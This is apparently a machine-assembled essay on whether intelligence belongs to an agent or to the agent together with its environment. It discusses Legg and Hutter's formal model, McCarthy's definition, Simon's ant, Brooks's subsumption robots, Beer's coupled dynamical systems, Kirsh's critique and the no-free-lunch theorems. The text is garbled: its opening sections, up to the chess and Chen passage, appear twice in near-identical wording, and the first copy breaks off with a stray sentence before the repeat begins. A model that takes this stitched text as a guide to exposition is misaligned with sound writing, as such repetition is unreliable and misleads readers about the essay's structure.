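# Is Intelligence in the Agent or in Its Interaction with the Environment?

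## What the claim says and what it denies

Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind have long debated whether intelligence belongs to an agent alone or to an agent together with its environment. An *agent* is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a chess program. One view places intelligence inside the agent, in whatever process chooses its actions. The opposing view is that this process and the environment jointly produce intelligent behaviour, and that intelligence is a property of the pair. The answer affects how researchers compare machines and how much they expect from improving a machine's program without changing its environment.

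Part of the disagreement is verbal. People who say that intelligence "depends on the environment" may mean a claim that almost nobody disputes or one that few accept, and they often offer evidence for the first as if it supported the second.

### The agent and its environment

Most formal work on the question starts from a simple model, which Legg and Hutter (2007) set out in general form in *Universal Intelligence*. The *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions. It sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats, producing a history, $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2\ldots$ The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is likewise a rule, written $\mu$, that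 takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a right guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the same policy wins only 18% of rounds, while an agent that keeps count will notice the bias and switch to guessing two heads, which wins 81%.

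A policy describes what an agent does without specifying how. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be anything, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. A list of answers written in advance and a program that works out each answer can have the same policy. So it helps to have a separate term, *optimising kernel*, for the search procedure, planner or learned network that selects the actions, considered apart from the agent's body, tools and surroundings.

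The boundary between agent and environment is less obvious than the model suggests. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), places a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment, along with an animal's muscles and skeleton. It treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's control, though the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. The boundary also depends on the modeller's purpose. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel, or choices of where to drive, and the chapter leaves the question of which level is right as an exercise. This complicates both the claim that intelligence is "inside the agent" and the claim that it is outside, because what counts as inside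 depends on the modeller's choice.

### Inside the agent, or between agent and world

The *internalist view* is that intelligence is a property of what goes on inside the agent. John McCarthy (2007) gave its best-known short statement in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, where he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition excludes strong legs, good tools and luck, though they also help an agent reach its goals. McCarthy described the computational part as a collection of mechanisms, some of them well understood and others not.

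His remarks on chess show why someone would subtract so much. He wrote that chess programs had reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player has, and made up the difference with huge amounts of computation. If that is right, two players can have the same results and differ in intelligence. Results are then evidence about the mechanism, as a fever is evidence about an infection. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, a survey of rival definitions, Chen (2026) makes a similar complaint about defining intelligence as adaptation to an environment. Tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect several species, yet hardly anyone calls them intelligent. Chen concludes that successful adaptation is more a result of intelligence than a definition of it.

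I find no comparable answer in McCarthy to the obvious follow-up, namely which computations count.

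## What the claim says and what it denies

Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind have long asked whether intelligence belongs to an agent alone or to an agent together with the world it acts in. An *agent* is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a chess program. One view is that intelligence lies inside the agent, in the process that chooses its actions. The opposing view is that this process and the agent's surroundings jointly produce intelligent behaviour, and that intelligence is a property of the pair. The answer affects how researchers compare machines, and how much they expect to gain from improving a machine's program without changing its surroundings.

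Part of the disagreement is verbal. People who say that intelligence "depends on the environment" may be making a claim that almost nobody disputes or one that few accept, and they often offer evidence for the first claim as if it supported the second.

### The agent and its environment

Most formal work on the question starts from a simple model, which Legg and Hutter (2007) set out in general form in *Universal Intelligence*. The *environment* is whatever responds to the agent's actions. It sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent sends back an action, and the cycle repeats, producing a history $o_1r_1a_1o_2r_2a_2\ldots$. The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is also a rule, $\mu$, which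 takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a right guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, that policy wins only 18% of rounds. An agent that keeps count can detect the bias and switch to guessing two heads, which wins 81%.

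A policy describes what an agent does but not how. Legg and Hutter allow anything as the agent, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. A list of prewritten answers and a program that computes each answer can have the same policy. It therefore helps to have a separate name, the *optimising kernel*, for the search procedure, planner or learned policy that selects the actions, considered apart from the agent's body, tools and surroundings.

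The boundary between agent and environment is less obvious than it looks in the model. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), places a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment, along with an animal's muscles and skeleton, because it treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. The boundary therefore marks the limit of the agent's control, though the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. The chapter also allows the boundary to vary with the modeller's purpose. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, presses on the accelerator or choices of where to drive, and the chapter leaves the right level as an exercise. This makes it awkward to say that intelligence is "inside the agent", because what counts as inside depends on the modeller's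 choice. Locating intelligence in "agent plus environment" is awkward for the same reason, since someone must first decide where to separate the two.

### Inside the agent, or between agent and world

The *internalist view* is that intelligence is a property of what goes on inside the agent. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) gave a well-known short statement of this view, defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "part" matters because strong legs, good tools and luck also help an agent reach its goals, and the definition excludes them. McCarthy described the computation as a collection of mechanisms, some well understood and others not.

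His remarks on chess show why someone would subtract so much. He wrote that chess programs had reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than human players have, making up the difference with huge amounts of computation. If that is right, two players can have the same results and differ in intelligence, and results are only evidence about the mechanism. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, similarly objects to defining intelligence as adaptation to an environment. Tardigrades survive freezing and some viruses infect several species, yet hardly anyone calls them intelligent. For Chen, successful adaptation is more a result of intelligence than a definition of it.

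The weak point is deciding which computations count as intelligent. McCarthy admitted that nobody could yet characterise them in general. Until someone can, the practical way to identify them is by what they achieve, which makes the definition depend on the world again. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) instead proposes a list of traits: motivation, prediction, a grasp of causality and learning from experience. It ties an agent's behaviour to its internal logic and treats physical form as irrelevant, but it also requires the agent's symbols to connect to the rules of an external environment, so even a position that leans internalist may need to refer to the world.

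The *interactionist view* is that intelligence is a property of the agent and its environment taken together. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2021) argues in *Adaptive Intelligence* that intelligence exists in the interaction of person, task and situation, not "in the person". He disagrees with most of his field, which treats intelligence as a trait of the person, whether it is one general ability or several. Beer presents a similar view from robotics and neuroscience in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, which holds that the proper unit of analysis for behaviour is the entire system of brain, body and environment. But this is a claim about what scientists should study, so one could accept it and still attribute intelligence to the animal alone.

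### Three claims under one name

The *dependence claim* is that how well an agent does depends on its environment. It would be false only if agents got the same results in every environment, and the coin game is a counterexample. In Legg and Hutter's example, changing the rules of chess would leave Garry Kasparov a formidable player but make Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, useless until people reworked it. Sternberg adds that a noisy, cold or stuffy examination room might change people's test scores. An internalist can agree with all of this. On McCarthy's definition, computation is only part of the ability to achieve goals, so that ability also depends on other things.

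Under the stronger *relativity claim*, nobody can rank agents by intelligence without first choosing a set of environments and deciding how much weight to give each one. Dominance would count against this claim, because an agent that did better than another in every environment would rank higher whatever environments and weights were chosen. Humans show something a little like dominance. Legg and Hutter report that people's performances in reasoning, spatial thinking, pattern identification and other mental tasks correlate positively, which is the finding behind the idea of general intelligence. Where such correlations are strong, many weightings will give roughly the same order.

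Sternberg replies that the tests share a context which people with Western schooling no longer notice. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century in every country studied, and most of the rise came in abstract reasoning, including the puzzles with geometric figures that psychologists had once thought free of culture. This is decent evidence that the choice of test matters more than it seems. It doesn't rule out the other response, ranking agents by their mechanisms instead of their scores, but that requires the general characterisation McCarthy lacked. One can also accept the relativity claim and defend one set of weights as the right one, as Legg and Hutter do with a formal measure that gives simpler environments more weight.

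The *bearer claim* is that the agent-environment system is intelligent, not the agent. It does not follow from the other two. Salt dissolves only in a liquid, and how well it dissolves depends on the liquid, yet solubility is a property of the salt. Legg and Hutter found that practically all proposed definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual who is interacting with an environment. Pei Wang's definition, the most widely endorsed of nine in an expert survey that Chen cites, also attributes intelligence to the agent, as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a published reply, calls that definition "agent-centric" and suggests giving task success a slightly larger role.

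For the same reason, much of Sternberg's evidence does not establish the bearer claim. He cites studies of London taxi drivers in which learning the street map enlarged part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. An internalist would look for the drivers' skill in that changed brain. Supporting the bearer claim requires cases where the surroundings do some of the work of selecting actions, as some philosophers say a notebook does for a person with a failing memory. The claim would add nothing if every such case could be explained equally well as an agent using an input. It would also be weakened if agents reliably kept their abilities when they moved from one environment to another. No single experiment is likely to settle the matter, and Sternberg himself calls accounts of this kind perspectives, which findings cannot strictly disprove.

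A similar-sounding claim is compatible with internalism. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* argues that intelligence is a capacity or resource, not an entity, so even very advanced AI need not be a single wilful being. A company can copy such a resource onto thousands of machines, but this leaves open whether each copy's surroundings are part of what is intelligent.

### Two senses of "interaction"

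The word "interaction" is ambiguous. It can mean a causal loop in which the agent's action changes the world, the changed world alters what the agent observes, and the new observation alters the next action. In statistics, it means that the effect of changing one factor depends on the level of another.

Biologists have argued about this ambiguity for decades. Moore (2018), in *Gene×Environment interaction*, traces the statistical sense to the statistician Ronald Fisher and illustrates it with pizza. A short time in the oven gives a good crust at high heat but raw dough at low heat, so cooking time and temperature interact. Developmental scientists who say that genes and environments interact mean instead that molecules physically act on one another as an organism grows. Tabery (2007), in *Biometric and Developmental Gene-Environment Interaction*, finds both concepts at the start of the research,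 the statistical one with Fisher and the developmental one with the biologist Lancelot Hogben. Reynolds, Turner and colleagues (2010) draw a similar distinction in *Interactionism in Personality and Social Psychology*, between a "mechanical" interactionism, which treats person and situation as separate factors, and a "dynamic" one, in which each continuously shapes the other.

Statistical and physical interaction do not imply each other. Moore imagines a researcher who measures men's hair and Halley's Comet's distance from the sun between 1910 and 1986. The comet moved away until 1948 and then came back, while the men kept losing hair. Hair loss therefore accompanies a receding comet before 1948 and an approaching one afterward. This is a statistical interaction, even though the comet and the hair do not physically interact. Two causes can also interact physically without showing any statistical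 interaction.

The two senses of interaction support different claims about intelligence. The relativity claim requires statistical interaction, because without it the gap between two agents, and therefore their order, would be the same in every environment. The bearer claim relies on the causal loop.

### Two agents in two mazes

An example with invented scores illustrates the difference. In a signposted maze, an arrow at each junction points towards the exit. In a changing maze, the walls move and the arrows go out of date. A reflex agent follows the nearest arrow. A planner searches a map for a route and searches again when a wall has moved, which takes time.

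| | Signposted maze | Changing maze | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex agent | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| Planner | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Average | 85 | 45 | 65 |

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006, first published 1974) sets out the standard way to break down such a table. Each score is the sum of the overall average, an effect of the agent, an effect of the environment, and a remainder called the interaction. The overall average here is 65. The planner averages 75 and the reflex agent 55, so the agent effects are +10 and −10. The signposted maze averages 85 and the changing maze 45, so the environment effects are +20 and −20. Without an interaction, the reflex agent would score 65 − 10 + 20 = 75 in the signposted maze. It scores 90, so the interaction is +15. The same calculation gives −15 for the planner in that maze. In the changing maze,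 the interaction is −15 for the reflex agent and +15 for the planner.

These averages count the two mazes equally. Suppose the signposted maze gets a weight $w$ and the changing maze $1-w$. Then

$$\text{reflex} = 90w + 20(1-w) = 20 + 70w$$

$$\text{planner} = 80w + 70(1-w) = 70 + 10w$$

The reflex agent has the higher average when $60w > 50$, which means the signposted maze has more than 5/6 of the weight. At exactly 5/6, both agents average about 78. An analyst who looked only at those averages would report that the choice of agent makes no difference, although the agents are 10 points apart in one maze and 50 in the other. Lewontin warned geneticists about the same problem, that the size of an "effect" depends on the mix of environments in the sample.

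Changing the weights on the mazes can flip the ranking only if each agent wins in one maze, so interaction alone is not enough. If the reflex agent scored 75 in the signposted maze instead of 90, some interaction would remain, but the planner would win in both mazes and therefore on every weighting. The exact threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring all four scores keeps the order within each maze but lowers the weight the reflex agent needs on the signposted maze to about 73%. This dependence on scale is a general feature of statistical interaction, and *The Meaning of Interaction* (Wang, Elston and Zhu, 2010) examines it for genetics.

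An internalist would compare the scores along each row. The reflex agent loses 70 points when it moves to the changing maze, while the planner loses only 10 because it can search. The reflex agent's 90 credits it with the work of whoever put up the arrows, who had already solved the maze. On this view, the planner is more intelligent, and a test that doesn't rank it higher has too many signposts.

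An interactionist would answer that the solution to the signposted maze is now on its walls, and that an arrow-follower and accurate arrows together form a system that finds the exit better than the planner does. The planner also relies on its surroundings. Its routes work only because the walls stay put long enough for it to walk them, and its score would also collapse in a maze that changed faster than it could search. So the question of which agent is more intelligent has no answer until someone specifies which mazes count.

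That last step is the relativity claim, and the crossing scores support it, at least for anyone who ranks agents by performance. They don't support the bearer claim, because two agents that ignored everything they observed and played out fixed lists of turns could in principle produce the same four scores. The statistical interaction could also be zero while both agents responded to the maze at every junction, as it would be if the reflex agent scored 60 and 50 and the planner scored 80 and 70. To defend the bearer claim, an interactionist has to show how the arrows and the arrow-follower produce each turn, and that treating them as one system explains something that "an agent reading a sign" does not.

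## Ants and robots, 1969 to 1995

An ant on a beach is the standard example of how surroundings shape an agent's behaviour. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, described it in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his 1969 book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. The ant is walking home over sand that wind and waves have moulded. It climbs a steep dunelet at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path, drawn on paper, is a string of irregular segments. Simon imagined that a friend who saw the drawing without knowing what had made it might guess a skier on a rocky slope, or a student searching for the proof of a theorem.

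Simon argued that the ant's path is complicated because the beach is. The ant has a general sense of where home lies, cannot see far, and deals with each obstacle as it comes. A machine of the same size with a few simple rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle, might behave much like the ant. Simon then replaced the word "ant" with "man", arguing that a human being, viewed as a behaving system, is also quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of human behaviour largely reflects the environment.

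Simon drew an internalist lesson from this, although it sounds interactionist. If the inner system is simple, psychologists can hope to describe it. He set out to show that only a few intrinsic properties of the mind limit how thought adapts to a problem, and that people learn everything else. Some of the simplicity comes from where he drew the boundary between the mind and its environment, because he counted a person's memory as part of the environment to which the person adapts. If a chess master's knowledge of chess counts as part of the environment, whatever remains in the mind is bound to look simple.

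The example is also about complexity rather than intelligence. A ball rolling down the same beach would leave an irregular track too. But the shape of the sand doesn't explain why the ant's track ends at its home.

Others took the ant as evidence for the opposite view. Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist at the University of Zurich, used it to argue that behaviour is always an interaction between agent and environment, so reducing the ant's path to its nervous system would be a category error. That seems right about behaviour. But Pfeifer declined to define intelligence, and proposed asking instead how interesting behaviour comes about. An internalist can agree that the ant and the beach together produce the path and still look for the intelligence in the ant.

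### Robots that use the world as their model

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted to build robots like Simon's ant. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he complained that Simon had raised the possibility that people are like the ant and then, within two pages, reduced human behaviour to arithmetic puzzles.

Earlier robots had worked in a fixed sequence. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to plan a route and then moved. The Cart, a robot at Stanford, did the same. Both were very slow, even though they ran on large computers elsewhere in the building and their designers had simplified the rooms for them. Most of the computing went into perception and building the model. If the world changed in the meantime, the plan could fail. The Cart lost track of its position because shadows moved with the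 sun.

Brooks's alternative, the *subsumption architecture*, has no central model. The designer starts with one layer, a small network that connects sensors to motors and produces one complete behaviour, such as not bumping into things. Once that works in a real, cluttered room, the designer adds a second layer that produces another behaviour, such as heading for a distant spot. The two layers run in parallel and exchange, at most, small numbers. The second does not call the first as a subroutine, and no central program supervises them. If they send different commands to the same motor, a built-in rule settles the conflict. The designer adds further layers in the same way.

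Allen, the first of these robots, had the two layers just described. It used sonar to avoid walls and people while the upper layer steered it towards a goal. Brooks reported that it outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computation, though he noted that Allen and Shakey performed different kinds of tasks.

A second robot, Herbert, collected soda cans. Its designer, Jonathan Connell, allowed it no memory lasting more than three seconds and no internal messages between its behaviours. Instead, each behaviour produced a physical change that triggered the next one:

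1. A laser scanner detected a can-like shape, and the wheels turned until the arm faced it.
2. The arm's circuits monitored the wheels. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to move.
3. Sensors on the arm located the can and guided the hand until there was a finger on each side of it.
4. The can interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closed.
5. The closed hand caused the arm to retract.

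Herbert also used its hand to find its way home. It had rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", and it chose between outbound and homebound sets by checking whether its fingers were apart or around a can. An advantage of this design was that events didn't have to happen in an expected order. If a person put a can in its hand, Herbert gripped it and pulled back its arm as usual.

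Brooks's evidence is better for the parts than for the whole. Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours, but he describes only one run in which it did everything together. (Its chips tended to work loose within 15 minutes.)

Brooks concluded from such robots that "the source of intelligence is not limited to just the computational engine". He also credited the robot's situation in the world, the way its sensors transform signals, and its physical coupling with its surroundings. This is a claim about where intelligence comes from, so one could accept it and still reject the bearer claim. Brooks thought it hard to say where intelligence stops and interaction with the environment starts, but added that in a sense it doesn't matter, since any useful intelligent system has to be in some world.

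Herbert is still a better case for the bearer claim than the taxi drivers were. When its wheels stop, the stop itself replaces a message between two parts of a program. When its fingers close on a can, they store one bit of memory. Without these, the robot's circuits no longer select the right actions. But the wheels and fingers are parts of the robot. They count as environment if the agent ends where its control circuits end, as in the reinforcement learning textbook, but not if it ends at its outer casing. So Herbert shows that action selection can extend beyond the computer, but not whether it extends beyond the robot.

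Brooks himself reported that observers thought Herbert was planning paths and building maps when it was doing neither. He took this to show how little machinery apparently purposeful behaviour requires, and wrote that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer". On McCarthy's definition, it shows instead that Herbert looked more intelligent than it was. Someone also had to design the robot's turning rules carefully to bring it back, much as someone had to put up the arrows in the signposted maze.

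Brooks held that an agent needs a body, partly because simulations let researchers assume away hard problems and partly because he thought symbols get their meaning from physical contact with the world. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni disputed the need for robots and proposed real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, as cheaper places to study complete agents. If Etzioni is right, the argument for studying agents in their environments doesn't depend on agents needing bodies.

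### Two coupled systems

What Brooks lacked was a precise way to describe an agent and its surroundings together. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, took one from the mathematics of change. A *dynamical system* is a set of quantities with a rule for how they change over time. Beer treats the agent as one such system and the environment as another, and lets each influence the other:

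$$\dot{x}_A = A\big(x_A;\ S(x_E);\ u_A\big)$$

$$\dot{x}_E = E\big(x_E;\ M(x_A);\ u_E\big)$$

Here $x_A$ is the state of the agent (the activity of its neurons, say), $x_E$ is the state of the environment, and a dot means "rate of change". The function $S$ stands for the senses, through which the environment's state affects the agent, and $M$ for the motors, through which the agent's state affects the environment. The terms $u_A$ and $u_E$ are each system's other settings. Because $x_E$ appears in the first equation and $x_A$ in the second, in general neither can be solved without the other. Beer concludes that agent and environment are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour.

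*Adaptive fit* is then a property of the agent and environment together. The agent fits its environment if the coupled system satisfies a chosen constraint as it evolves, for example that an animal's energy reserves never run out.

A small invented example shows what this adds. Let $x_E$ be how far a pole leans and $x_A$ how hard an agent pushes against the lean:

$$\dot{x}_A = x_E - 2x_A \qquad\qquad \dot{x}_E = x_E - k\,x_A$$

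Without a push, any lean grows. The push builds up while the pole leans and otherwise fades. The number $k$ measures how much a push moves the pole, so a heavy pole has a low $k$. The constraint is that the lean must die away. For a linear pair of equations like this one, that happens when the sum of the diagonal coefficients is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the sum is $-2+1=-1$ and the determinant is $(-2)(1)-(1)(-k)=k-2$, so the agent fits any pole with $k$ above 2. It steadies a pole with $k=3$ and drops one with $k=1$, but the outcome can't be predicted from the agent's equation alone, because $k$ isn't in it. With $k=3$ the pole also swings back and forth as it settles. Neither equation can produce a swing alone, so the swing is a property of the pair.

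But the same mathematics also supports an internalist view. Suppose a second agent responds twice as strongly to a lean, so that its equation is $\dot{x}_A = 2x_E - 2x_A$. The determinant becomes $2k-2$, so this agent steadies every pole with $k$ above 1, including every pole the first agent can steady and some it can't. Although fit is a relation between agent and environment, the second agent fits more environments because of a difference inside it.

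The equations are also general enough to describe a river and its bank, each of which changes the other. Beer later wrote in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mere mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. The framework can express the claim that behaviour comes from agent and environment together, but deciding which of these pairs are intelligent requires a separate criterion.

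### Kirsh's objection

The most thorough contemporary criticism of Brooks came from David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. His *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991) replied to an earlier Brooks paper and to the suggestion that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts. By a concept, Kirsh meant more than an internal signal that correlates with something outside the agent. An agent with the concept "red" can recognise what red things have in common and consider that something else, even something absent, might be red.

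Kirsh conceded that someone doing a jigsaw puzzle doesn't need to think ahead, because a piece either fits a gap or doesn't, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. A player can even try a piece in the gap to see which feature matters. Kirsh called this kind of behaviour *situation-determined* and thought there was more of it than AI researchers had realised. It works only if the agent can perceive enough cues from where it is and the actions those cues prompt don't lead to traps further on.

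Many ordinary tasks don't meet these conditions, because the information needed to choose an action isn't available to the senses at the time. Someone making tea for guests may pour and stir without thought, but has to get out enough cups for people who may be in another room, and arrange them so that they stay on the tray during the walk to the parlour. Other tasks depend on what another person will do, or on a danger that is still out of sight. A cook following a new recipe has to translate instructions that weren't written from any particular point of view. In conversation, what a person says next may have little to do with anything in view.

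He supported the point with harder cases. A robot that reaches a dead end can go back the way it came only if it recognises from behind the landmarks it saw from the front, and a stored snapshot is not enough for that. A robot that identifies Coke cans by a streak of red has no basis for deciding what to do with a coffee cup, because what cans and cups have in common is not a simple visual feature like a red streak. A radio repairman whose usual fixes have failed has to work out why the set behaves as it does, since the same symptom can call for different repairs.

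Kirsh rejected the obvious defence that reasoning is too slow for real life. When people talk, he argued, they choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and nobody doubts that concepts are involved. If conceptual processing can be that fast in language, it might be fast elsewhere.

These points are consistent with the claim that behaviour depends on the environment, but they limit how much the environment can contribute. The agent has to carry any relevant information that its surroundings don't supply. Recent theorems about what a capable agent must contain develop the same idea.

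Brooks said that critics had misread him. He rejected central, symbolic models that a planner manipulates, but not all representation. His best reply was Toto, a robot built by Maja Matarić that wandered around offices following walls. Each time Toto detected a new landmark, an unused element in its network came to represent that landmark and was linked to the elements for neighbouring ones. To send Toto to a landmark it couldn't see, a higher layer activated that landmark's element. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up distance, until it reached the element for Toto's current position, which then gave the direction of the shortest route. As the robot moved, the next element took over. Toto therefore had a map, a goal and a plan of sorts, though no separate planner read the map. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks claimed that robots of this kind had shown representations,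 expectations, plans, goals and learning.

Toto is a partial answer to the objection, because it acts on something absent without using sentences or a central program. Brooks could add that nobody had shown the traditional methods would scale up either, and that attaching a reasoning system to a reactive one only postponed the reasoning system's problems. He expected thought to emerge as robots coped with more complex worlds, and he called the question of who was right empirical.

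The reply still partly supports the internalist, because Toto's map is inside Toto. It also does not address the recipe or the radio, which require combining known ideas in new ways, and Brooks acknowledged that his laboratory had not yet got a robot to learn a new behaviour module. By 1991 both men accepted that there had to be some inner machinery, but they disagreed about its form and how much of it there was.

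### Moving the work onto the bench

Kirsh himself gave a better reply on behalf of the interactionists. The tea-maker who must remember the number of guests can set out one cup for each and then fill the cups. Thinking ahead is still necessary, but only once, because afterwards the cups on the tray show how many guests there are. In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, Kirsh (1995) collected many such habits from videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things.

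A mechanic repairing an alternator, for example, takes it apart, cleans or replaces the pieces and has to put them back in the right order. If only one piece fits at each stage and the pieces are in a heap, the mechanic may have to try every remaining piece each time. For 20 pieces, the worst case is $20+19+\dots+1=210$ tries, and this number grows with the square of the number of pieces. If the mechanic instead lays the pieces in a row while removing them, the next piece to fit is always the next in the row, so 20 tries are enough. The mechanic no longer has to search for the right piece or remember the order. Kirsh warned against treating such counts as measurements of mental effort, because people have shortcuts of their own.

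He also gave a test for actions of this sort, which is whether the agent would still need the action if an oracle instantly and correctly answered any question about what to do next. A cook with an oracle would still have to fry the egg, but a mechanic with one would have no reason to lay the parts in a row. If an oracle would make an action pointless, the action changes the information available to the agent and doesn't physically bring the task closer to completion.

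Some of the savings are measurable. In the computer game Tetris, players must fit falling shapes together, and they often rotate a shape soon after it appears, before deciding where to put it. Rotating it with a button takes about 200 milliseconds, while imagining the rotation takes between 1,000 and 1,800. Kirsh's *Complementary Strategies* reports a pilot experiment in which five people added up pictures of coins. They got 68% of the sums wrong when they had to keep their hands still and 42% wrong when they could point. Pointing also reduced their time from 22.5 seconds to 18.7. Five people are very few, but the coins stayed on the page throughout, so the gain came from pointing's effect on attention and memory.

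*Agent-environment computation*, a page from the Berlin research cluster Science of Intelligence, adds the simpler example of a person who draws a circle in sand with a rope tied to a stick. The rope keeps the radius constant, so the arm doesn't have to. The page concludes that what lies between agent and environment matters more than what is inside the agent. The example is weak support for that conclusion, because the rope helps only if someone has thought of using it.

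Kirsh wrote more cautiously that when an agent and its surroundings interact as fast and as closely as in Tetris, it may be plausible to treat the two as one computational system. This is close to the bearer claim, and philosophers soon made a bolder version of it with the example of a notebook. The alternator example supports this claim less well than Tetris does. The row of parts stores an order that the mechanic created and must know how to read, whereas the Tetris screen carries out a rotation that the player would otherwise have to do mentally.

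In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup of Google DeepMind apply Kirsh's idea of the workspace to the theory of learning from reward. That theory usually assumes that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next (the *Markov* assumption). In such a world nobody would need to tidy a bench or write a note, because the bench would already be in order. Where the assumption fails, part of the agent's job is to make its situation easier to act in. The researchers argue that maximising reward explains this behaviour poorly, because laying out parts earns no immediate reward and standard methods have trouble tracing a later success back to it. They propose a second drive, *coherence*, towards a good coupling between agent and environment. They sketch a way to express it with complex numbers but leave the full development to later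 work.

They accept that an agent that arranges its workspace may well end up with more reward, and claim only that reward isn't what drives the arranging. It is hard to trace success back to preparation, but that may be a fault of current learning methods. A mechanic lays the parts in a row because that makes the repair quicker, and it isn't obvious that the mechanic needs another motive.

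## Averaging over all environments, 1997 to 2015

Brooks built his robots to work in ordinary offices, so their success may depend as much on the offices as on the robots. An obvious way to separate the two is to test an agent in many environments and average the results, because the peculiarities of any one environment should cancel out. An average over every possible environment might even depend only on the agent. That would suit an internalist, who could then rank agents by performance without first choosing where to test them.

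Any such average needs weights, however. Counting every environment equally looks like the neutral choice, but it turns out to make the average useless.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search algorithms, which look for the best of a finite set of options, such as the cheapest route for a van. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every option a value. The algorithm is not given $f$. It tries one option at a time, using the options already tried and their values to choose the next, and never tries the same option twice. Its performance depends only on the values it finds, not on how fast it runs.

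Write $P(f)$ for the probability that $f$ is the problem at hand, and $M(a,f)$ for how well algorithm $a$ does on it. The expected performance of $a$ is then

$$M(a)=\sum_f P(f)\,M(a,f)$$

This calculation extends the averaging in the two-maze example to every possible problem. Wolpert and Macready interpret it geometrically. The probabilities form one list of numbers and the algorithm's results form another, and the algorithm does better the more closely the two are "aligned".

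Their theorem states that if every $f$ is equally probable, the sum is the same for every algorithm. On average, an algorithm that always moves uphill finds the highest point no sooner than one that always moves downhill, and neither finds it sooner than random search.

Three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible fillings. One algorithm opens box 1 and then box 2. Another opens box 1, and then opens box 2 if it found a 1 or box 3 if it found a 0. Across the eight fillings, both algorithms find each of the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly twice. An algorithm gains nothing here by using what it has learned, because when all fillings are equally likely, the content of one box carries no information about the others.

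An algorithm that beats another on some problems must therefore lose to it on others by the same total amount, so weighting all problems equally produces no ranking. The two can still differ in how they win, for example if one wins rarely but by a wide margin. But neither dominates the other over the full set of problems. This is good evidence for the relativity claim, at least for search, because dominance would have counted against it.

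Critics answer that nobody faces all problems with equal probability. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the tie occurs. If the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that for each problem it also contains every version with the same values shuffled among the options. Real problems rarely come in such sets. On a map of hills, neighbouring points have similar heights, and shuffling the heights turns the hills into noise. A set that contains the hills but not the noise isn't closed, so one algorithm can do better on it than another. Igel and Toussaint add that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets of problems.

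The critics are right that practical problems don't come in the mixtures that produce ties. But *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) points out that knowing that the world is non-uniform isn't enough to choose an algorithm. The best algorithm depends on how the world departs from uniformity, and someone has to specify that first. The critics have therefore replaced one set of weights with another, which the relativity claim allows. An internalist needs a reason to think that one set of weights is right for everyone.

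### A preference for simple problems

The leading candidate gives more weight to simple problems. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, defend it as follows. Suppose that some unknown computer program generated the problem, and that every program is as likely as its length allows, as if someone had tossed a coin for each bit. Problems with short programs then come up far more often than problems that need long ones. The resulting weights are the *universal distribution*:

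$$m(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

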